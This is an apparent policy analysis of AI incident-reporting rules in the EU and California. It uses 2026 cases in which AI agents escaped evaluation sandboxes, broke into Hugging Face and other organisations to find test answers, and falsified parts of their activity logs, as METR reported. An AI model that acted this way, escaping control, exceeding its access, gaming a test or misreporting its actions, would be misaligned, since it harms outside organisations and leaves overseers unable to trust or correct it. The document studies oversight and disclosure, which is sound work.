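The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than California's law and creates two duties to report them. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report to national authorities.

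One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a German company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, and the tool rejects almost every applicant over 50. The toolmaker would have to report this to Germany's market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale there, and the model's developer might have to report it to the AI Office.

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means those with capabilities at the frontier. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of detailed rules for such models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within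 a few years.

The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed who receives some of the reports on high-risk systems, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026). If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the company usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with exceptions including systems that run critical infrastructure. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

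### What counts as a serious incident

The Act uses one definition for both duties. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination
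- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident can count even if it harms only one person. The harm must have happened, so a near miss does not count, although OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) loosely includes systems that may cause harm. The payroll break-in that falls outside California's definition would have a good chance of counting here if the workers were in Europe, because copying 40,000 people's records would probably breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

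Lawmakers wrote the definition for systems, so it is hard to apply to a model. A model is one component of a system, which also has instructions, tools, data and an interface. If the hiring tool discriminates, the cause may be the model, the toolmaker's instructions or the old hiring records the toolmaker supplied. The model's developer may know little about this unless the toolmaker explains it.

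The word "indirectly" makes the problem worse. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treated an indirect link to harm as enough. For example, a system might misread a scan, and a doctor who relied on it might give the wrong treatment. If the same reasoning applies to models, a developer whose model runs inside thousands of products could have to report harm that it had no realistic way to prevent.

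Theft of a model's weights raises the opposite problem, because it may be extremely dangerous even though no system has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet. The developer could call the loss serious harm to property, since the weights may be worth a lot of money, or it could say that nothing reportable has happened.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance settles neither question for models. The Commission noted that the Act does not define "incident", and it left reports under Article 55 out of the guidance.

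### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", which could mean two days or three weeks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines in its Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025), and most of them match those in Article 73. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

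| What the incident led to | First report on a model, under the Code | Report on a high-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
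| Breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Under Article 73, the period can also start when the business using the system learns of the incident. If a hospital waits a week before telling its supplier, the supplier may have only eight of its 15 days left.

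The five-day deadline is the Code's main addition. It covers theft of a model's weights by people, a model copying its own weights to another computer, and cyberattacks, which would include break-ins like those of 2026, after which OpenAI notified EU authorities. However, the chapter's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a signatory that lost its weights could still argue that there was no serious incident until someone suffered harm. Latham & Watkins noted that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open. A prudent developer would report anyway, because a five-day deadline for theft makes little sense if theft alone is never reportable.

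The developer then updates its first report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It can leave the root cause for later reports but, unlike in California, must eventually give one.

Signatories also have to look for incidents. They review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and they tell customers and other outsiders how to report incidents to them or to the authorities. In the hiring case, the model's developer might first learn about the discrimination from a newspaper.

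The AI Office can also learn about near misses through the Model Report, which signatories give the office when they release a model. The report explains the model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable. If near misses seriously undermine that explanation, the company must update the report and give the office the new version within five business days of approving it. Only national security law can justify redactions in the office's copy. The public gets at most a summary, without sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken the model's safeguards.

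#### What signing changes

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies to every developer of a model with systemic risk. Developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

If thieves stole the weights of a Meta model, Meta could argue that reporting the theft ten days later was still "without undue delay", but it would not know whether officials agreed until they responded. A company that signs the Code gives up that flexibility in exchange for a standard that officials have already accepted. The AI Office monitors whether signatories follow the Code, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

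### One theft, field by field

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for incident reports on models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the nine items the Code requires, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists.

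Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's password to copy the weights of a French developer's newest model between 3 and 6 May 2027. The developer has signed the Code. On 10 May a security engineer investigates an odd transfer and concludes that the files were probably the weights. The developer's first report is due by 15 May.

| Field | First report, by 15 May | What the final report adds |
|---|---|---|
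| 1. Start and end dates | 3 to 6 May, estimated from server logs | The intruder first logged in on 28 April |
| 2. Harm, and who suffered it | The developer lost control of its weights; no known injuries | Someone has offered the weights for sale; still no known injuries |
| 3. Chain of events | The intruder logged in as a contractor, reached a storage server and copied files over three nights | The contractor had typed the password into a fake login page |
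| 4. Model involved | The model's name and version | No change |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | A description of the server logs and the list of copied files | An outside investigator's report |
| 6. Response | Canceled the password, disconnected the server and called the police | Two people must now approve any copying of weights |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Ask hosting companies to look for the files | Warn other developers about the fake login page |
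| 8. Root cause | Not due yet | One account could copy all the weights, and the alarm ignored small transfers |
| 9. Related patterns, including near misses | Not due yet | Two failed attempts to enter the same server in March |

The investigation is still open four weeks later, so the developer has to send an update by 12 June and another by 10 July. If the incident is resolved on 20 July, the final report is due by 18 September. The developer must then keep its records for at least five years.

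It is hard to say when a theft of model weights is resolved, because copies could circulate for years. The developer would probably choose the day it fixed the security gap. The AI Office might want updates for as long as the weights were for sale, but most would contain nothing new. It would be more sensible to close the case once the gap is fixed and treat any harm from the stolen copy as a new incident.

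The template fits theft badly in other ways. The root cause field is for what the model produced and which inputs led to it, but in a theft the model produces nothing, so the developer can describe only the safeguards that failed. The template also lacks a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which the law firm act legal would have expected. Until one is added, the developer could state the report's stage in the first line, so that an official does not mistake a later version for a report of another theft.

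### Who may read the report

The AI Office handles what signatories send it under Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. The rule binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code
- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
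- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Officials may request only the data they strictly need to assess risk and use their powers. They must secure it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. Trade secret protection has exceptions, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

In the theft case, the AI Office could share the French developer's report with authorities in other EU countries. Sharing it with the US or British government would be useful if the person selling the weights were in that country, but the AI Office could do so only under an agreement that guaranteed adequate confidentiality. Rival developers would have no right to see the report.

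A journalist could ask for the report under the EU's general rules on access to documents. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request is therefore harder to refuse than under California's blanket exemption. The developer can publish its own account at any time.

Reports under Article 73 can reach more officials. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. If an incident involves fundamental rights, they must also tell the public bodies that protect those rights, so the German authority would tell the equality agency about the hiring case. The German authority would have seven days to take appropriate measures. The toolmaker would have to investigate, and would have to tell the authorities before changing the tool in any way that could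 affect a later evaluation of the cause. An exact copy of the original tool would preserve the evidence while the toolmaker worked on a repair.

The AI Office can still act against a company that reports, even though the report is confidential. Signatories of the Code agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but act legal wondered whether this would hold in practice. The French developer's final report would describe a storage server with weak protection, and the AI Office, which reads the report, also checks whether the company protected its model properly.

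When setting fines for AI systems under the Act, officials must consider whether the company itself reported the infringement, but the rules on fines for models don't include this requirement. The Commission could make developers more candid by announcing that it would treat prompt, complete reports as a reason for a lower fine.

### A channel for insiders

If the French developer hid the theft, one of its engineers could tell the AI Office directly. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure online channel that the Commission opened at the end of November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language, with supporting documents, and the sender may remain anonymous. Employees, managers, shareholders and contractors may use it, whereas California's law leaves out contractors.

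Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* says the whistleblower tool covers developers of general-purpose models and the systems that the AI Office supervises directly. People without a professional connection to the company can use a separate complaints tool.

The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026, a date given in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). An engineer who used the channel before then had to rely on anonymity or on any other law that applied. The directive works through the laws of EU member states, so it would probably do little for an engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco.

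The protection also concerns breaches of the Act, so an engineer who thinks her company's model is dangerous is in a weaker position if the company has followed every rule. The Code goes further and counts it as one sign of a healthy company that it does not retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. But that is only an example of good practice, and she probably could not sue over it.

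### The position since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents from a developer and get access to a model to test it. If its tests raise serious concerns, it can request safeguards, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An independent scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

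A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, including the duty to report incidents, can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Enforcement may begin out of public view. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it formally requests information, access to a model or safeguards. A company that fixes its reporting during these talks might never receive a formal decision. The rules are clearer for AI systems that the office supervises directly. If it decides that a company has broken the rules for those systems, it must publish the decision with the company's name and any penalty.

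#### Did the omnibus delay Article 73?

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Lawyers could read the postponement's effect on incident reporting in two ways. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. However, before the law was final, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties facing a delay.

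The safest description is that Article 73 is in force but has almost nothing to apply to for now. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, which the omnibus postponed. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see how a company could legally be the provider of a high-risk system and owe a report.

Many authorities were not ready to receive reports. The trade publication Forkast (2026) wrote that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

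None of this delays Article 55. If the hiring tool discriminated tomorrow, the developer of the underlying model might have to report it, but the toolmaker, which knows more about the cause, probably would not have to.

### Would other developers hear about it?

The people who sent the fake login page to the French developer's contractor may have sent it to other companies' contractors too. The AI Office would know about the page by September, when it received the final report, and possibly earlier from an update. The rules on general-purpose models don't require the office to warn anyone else in the industry.

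The AI Office is free to issue warnings, because Article 78 does not prevent officials from doing so, and the developer can ask for one in the seventh field of the template. But the channels the office has opened mostly bring information in. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes three channels that carry reports to the office: a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a whistleblower tool. Signatories of the Code recognize that cooperation may include agreements to share information about risks, but it is up to them to initiate such agreements.

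The experts who led the Code's drafting expected the AI Office to receive unique information about how developers manage risk. In their statement, they urged it to use that knowledge in international discussions and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, but they did not ask it to share lessons with the developers.

The AI Office could do this without much new machinery. A short notice could describe the fake login page, explain how to recognize it and recommend that two people approve any copying of weights, without naming the French developer or revealing that the theft had succeeded. The office could send it to every developer that must report under Article 55, including companies outside the Frontier Model Forum.

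## Which channels carried the news of the 2026 AI agent break-ins?

Most news of the 2026 AI agent break-ins came out publicly. Victims and developers announced some of the break-ins, and outside researchers found others that the developers had missed or kept quiet about. Companies and governments had built confidential channels, but only the EU's is certain to have carried a report of the best-known break-in, the attack on Hugging Face.

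### Who told whom about Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out without outside help. It reported the attack to law enforcement and, on 16 July, told the public. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, the company said that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and that it was still checking whether customers or partners had lost data. Hugging Face could not say whose system it was.

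OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure. It concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and announced this the next day. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

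The news therefore went from the victim to the public, and from there to the company responsible. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack, and OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker. Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it could not use the forum to ask all the large American developers at once whether the agents were theirs. If Hugging Face had told only the police, OpenAI might have taken longer to check its own tests.

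OpenAI also notified the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of this breach but may not require one for similar breaches in future. It is unclear how quickly OpenAI sent its notice. If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, and ran from when OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, the report was due by 25 July.

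The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about incidents in their cybersecurity tests. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article relaying a Euronews story, describes a dispute over whether the Act covers tests that a company runs before releasing a model. It would be harder to tell whether the Act covers a breach by an unreleased model alone.

#### What the August investigators could not ask

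On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and the research centers METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. OpenAI set the conditions for their work, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

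Their report therefore contained useful information about the agents but little about the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, called it a good job that left open what OpenAI knew and when.

Part of the answer came in September from Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's network as early as 13 May, more than six weeks before the period that the investigators could study. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that two outside experts agreed with him about who was responsible. Nobody has found evidence that the May probing led to a breach.

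OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report did mention the theft of one user's credential, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. OpenAI said it had since told Hugging Face privately about the new findings. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but only if OpenAI had also changed its tests or Hugging Face had strengthened its defenses. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

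### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's SB 53 was the first law in the country to require reports of critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published by LawAI, tests the breach against the law's four categories and concludes that the law arguably did not cover it.

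**Access to a model's weights.** The intruder reached datasets and credentials, but there were no reports that it had taken a frontier model's weights. This category also requires a death or an injury, and nobody was hurt.

**A catastrophic risk that becomes real.** The breach caused limited financial loss, far below the $1 billion in the law's definition.

Most people would probably choose **loss of control**, because the agents left the environment OpenAI had put them in and attacked a company that had no part in the test. But the definition again requires death or bodily injury.

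**Deception of the developer** is the only category that requires no harm, so the dispute is about it. An event qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, did so outside a test meant to provoke deception, and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation gave this suspicion of deception more support, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

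KQED and LawAI read the second part differently. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behavior, while this test was designed to measure hacking. Their reading fits the words of the law better. If the exclusion covered every test, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened before a model's release.

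They considered the third part the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with little damage falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. However, SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that has carried out a cyberattack without instructions has shown that it can do this. The developer makes the first judgment, though, and it has an incentive to prefer the narrower reading.

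California officials agreed that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark shows which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

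Snow's conclusion is defensible, but he gave it 16 days before METR reported on the falsified logs. Arnold and Llerena criticize SB 53 for this problem. The law makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer and whether the event shows a greater risk, but that may be impossible to tell without the facts a report would supply.

The New York and Illinois laws would not have done better than California's. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so New York's 72-hour deadline speeds up reporting only for events that the definition covers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach, but that claim can't be tested.

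Data breach laws still applied, but they mainly require the organization that holds the data to give notice. Hugging Face had to work out whether it was required to notify anyone about an attack by OpenAI's agents, and at first it didn't know who the attacker was.

### The other break-ins

The Hugging Face case became public quickly because the victim noticed the attack. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. It waited one day in the Hugging Face case, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain from a delay.

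Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its own tests. Meta disclosed unauthorized access to outside systems at about the same time, and Google later disclosed a case. KQED had warned in late July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and others did not prove that nothing had happened.

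Other cases became public only through outsiders. On 4 September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a dormant German wiki in May. Researchers also traced activity on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI employees did not realize at first that their AI was responsible.

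| Event | Who discovered it | First known recipient outside the company | Public disclosure | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognized its agents on 20 July | Law enforcement, from Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 and 10 |
| Probing of Hugging Face, by 13 May | OpenAI found part of it; an independent researcher found more in September | Unclear | In part on 26 August, more fully in September | 105 for the first part |
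| German wiki, May | Outside researchers | Unclear | Reuters, 4 September | 96 to 126 |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI knew in August | Australian government, 10 September | Date unclear | 72 to 101 until the government heard |
| Three organizations, from April | Anthropic, in a review of its tests | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Visa forms on a State Department site, May and August | Anthropic | US government, from Anthropic | Anthropic, October | Four to five months for the earliest |

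The ranges are there because only the month is public for some events. In the visa forms case, a developer took an embarrassing incident directly to the government. It was not a break-in, since the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

The table is far from complete. In November, the California government referred to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The public cases are also probably the easier ones to discover, because an organization noticed an intruder or agents left traces on a website anyone could inspect.

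### Did OpenAI use the Forum's channel?

It is unknown whether OpenAI warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, before or after its public statement. The agreement would have allowed it to, since skill in cyberattacks and the ability to act without human direction are both capabilities of concern. Competitors that ran similar tests needed to know what had failed in OpenAI's test environment.

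The dates are slight evidence against an early, specific warning from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's oldest case went back to April, but it published its findings only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. If OpenAI had used the channel in May, when it first detected irregular activity, Anthropic would have had a reason to look sooner. A warning on 20 or 21 July is possible, but its effect would be hard to distinguish from that of the public statement, which came at about the same time.

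Other confidential messages are just as hard to trace. OpenAI has not made clear which American authorities it contacted in July or what it told them. Its confidential summaries to Cal OES on internal use of its models might have mentioned the irregular activity in May, or the company might have judged the activity unrelated to catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty that depends on a risk assessment creates a perverse incentive if it sets no minimum standards for the assessment, because a company can reduce its obligations by assessing less.

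Public statements left gaps too. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, drawing partly on questions from Stephen Casper, an AI researcher:

- how hard it was to escape from the test environment
- whether the task put strong pressure on the agents to cheat
- how long it took to detect the breach and then to stop it
- whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before

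They credited outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with analyzing the breach well from public facts alone. Their list shows that SB 53's "short and plain statement" would have added little even if the law had applied.

### The repairs on offer

The fullest set of proposals came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written for GovAI by Zaheed Kara in September, makes seven recommendations for US states and the EU. The right-hand column applies each one to the events of 2026.

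| GovAI's recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI would have had to report the May probing of Hugging Face once it recognized its agents |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | No argument over whether a test before release counts |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could have studied May, and OpenAI's own decisions |
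| Make it easier to tell whose agent it was | Hugging Face might have known whom to call before 21 July |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Logs from the spring would still exist when someone asked for them |
| Try out safe harbors for candid, early reports | OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to delay telling Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers would have received an account of what failed |

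Rules on keeping data would be easy and inexpensive to carry out, and they would help every later investigation. Attribution is much harder. A developer could give each test agent a recognizable identifier, but an agent that leaves its test environment may not keep it, and criminals who run open-weight models would not use one. A private way for a victim to ask the main developers to search their own logs would be simpler, and it would have been enough for Hugging Face.

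Safe harbors also conflict with independent investigations, which produce evidence that can be used in lawsuits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A safe harbor that blocked such a lawsuit would leave victims without a remedy. One that protected a company only from penalties for late or incomplete reports would be easier to justify but would do less to reassure the company's lawyers.

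On 21 August, OpenAI made a narrower request, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The company defines these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, and the Medicare portal case probably does too. The German wiki case may not, because agents can take over a public website without accessing confidential information. The visa forms case doesn't fit, and neither would an agent that escaped its sandbox and did nothing more.

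The word "could" makes the definition broader than SB 53's, since conduct might count even if no data leaked. The duty to monitor is even more important, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and OpenAI had failed to notice its agents in May. Calvin, often a critic of the company, welcomed the request because many policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, was less impressed, writing that some companies now asking for regulation had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI also made the request in the last days of California's legislative session and did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendment failed.

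Wiener, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and other lawmakers responded on 3 September by jointly calling on frontier companies to slow development. Slowing down might give companies time to secure their tests, but it would not help victims find out whose agents had broken in or require anyone to warn the next target.

### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

GovAI would legally require developers to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers share them voluntarily. It argues that too many minor reports make the serious ones harder to notice, and that companies will warn each other less if a warning can trigger a regulator's deadline.

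The events of 2026 support GovAI's view on who should decide what gets reported. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta observed in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still choose how, when and what to report after a breakout. GovAI noted that the public had learned of the incidents from independent researchers, the companies involved, their victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The Forum's channel had existed for more than a year by then. It may have carried useful warnings that outsiders cannot see, but it did not lead OpenAI to recognize the agents as its own before Hugging Face's announcement.

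Another problem with voluntary reporting is that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet, as Arnold and Llerena warn. After OpenAI identified itself as the attacker in a statement, the attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress made demands. A competitor with a similar break-in that nobody had noticed faced none of this. A legal duty to report would put both companies in the same position, at least if inspectors could detect a company that stayed silent.

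The Forum's argument about volume is stronger, because most notices of attempted sandbox escapes would describe tests that had worked as intended. Aviation's experience with voluntary reports also supports the Forum. But pilots know what they did when they decide whether to report it, and OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. The main obstacle in May was poor monitoring, which a safe harbor alone does not fix.

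To handle the volume, Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the burden of a report to its subject, so that a law with light paperwork can cover many more events. They would also accept periodic reports that combine and anonymize minor events. For example, a developer might tell the state every three months that its agents had left their sandboxes 40 times in two million test runs, and that two of them had reached the internet. A rising number would show officials where to look, and the company would not have to write up each case.

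A prompt individual report should be compulsory once an agent reaches a computer that belongs to someone else, even if the agent does no damage, because another organization may need to search its own systems. The probing in May would have required such a report. Events that stay inside the developer's own network can go into the periodic totals, and engineers can share the technical details voluntarily through the Forum or a scheme such as SAFE.

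This would not remove the Forum's concern about deadlines, because a developer that warned its competitors about an agent on a stranger's server would also have to tell the state. But it would have to tell the state whether or not it warned them, so it would gain nothing by keeping quiet. The weak point is enforcement, because companies could easily ignore a duty to report near misses if, as under SB 53, the state had no clear power to check their logs.

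### What has become law since

As of early December 2026, no American law required AI developers to report near misses. Newsom signed two related bills in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither widens the definition of an incident. An executive order directed state agencies to implement both laws faster and brought together four experts to recommend further changes.

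*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a panel's proposals on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. According to CalMatters, the panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

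The shorter deadline would not apply to events outside the definition. If that deadline had been in force and the definition had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report it by 2 September, eight days before it told Australia. The report would have gone to California, where someone would still have had to warn Australia.

The federal government has demanded incident reports without a new law. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm, Hoefer reported. The official in charge of the process was still designing it, so it was unclear what a company should send or what would happen if it sent nothing.

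Newsom wants California to act first, and on 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December, which left them about two weeks. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

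## Which findings should stay confidential, and which should be published?

A law requiring developers to report every incident would not settle how much of each report to publish. Publishing a finding gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time. Attackers can use it immediately, but defenders benefit only if they can act on it. The case for keeping a finding confidential therefore depends on how many defenders can act on it and how quickly a fix can spread.

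### When secrecy helps

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe analyze whether publishing AI research reduces its misuse. They argue that publication helps attackers less if those attackers would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if it leads more people to look for a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to distribute.

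Suppose attackers would find a flaw on their own in 30 days, and its maker can repair it in 10. If the finder tells only the maker, the repair is ready 20 days before attackers find the flaw, whereas publication would give them 10 days to exploit it. Now suppose the maker would need 60 days working alone, but only 20 if publication let outside engineers help. A private warning then leaves the flaw open to attackers for 30 days, and publication for only 20. By this simplified count, publication is better when the public repair time is shorter than the private repair time minus the time attackers would take to find the flaw themselves.

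Real cases are more complicated because publication also attracts people who would never have found the flaw. Twenty days of exposure to thousands of amateurs may do more harm than 30 days of exposure to a few spies, but it may do less if the spies are targeting a power grid. Nobody knows how long attackers would take to find the flaw on their own, and a company that prefers secrecy will tend to assume a long time.

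Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the debate about AI had borrowed its conclusions from computer security, where disclosure often favors defenders. A browser maker can write one patch and send it to most users within days, but misuse of AI often exploits something that no company can patch. If a cloned voice persuades a bank clerk to transfer money, every bank has to change how its staff verify callers. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore wanted AI researchers to learn from a wider range of fields, such as biology, where a defense may be a vaccine that takes years to develop.

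The comparison with software is even weaker for models with released weights, because the repair in the calculation above never reaches copies that people have already downloaded. A rule borrowed from software, such as publishing after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, would only delay when attackers learn the method. Complete secrecy does not work either, because thousands of businesses run their own copies and nobody could warn them all in confidence. They need a public warning and a filter they can install, even though a skilled attacker might work out from the filter what it blocks.

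*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for the United States, is loosely based on software practice but involves many more defenders. A government coordinator would receive evidence that a model had a dangerous ability and pass it to the agencies, developers and computing companies that could respond, before the public learned of it. This partly answers Shevlane and Dafoe, because a health agency that cannot patch a virus can still stock tests and treatments. However, the proposal also notes that training a model to a given level of capability becomes much cheaper over time. Secrecy therefore provides only limited time, and it does little good if nobody uses that time to prepare.

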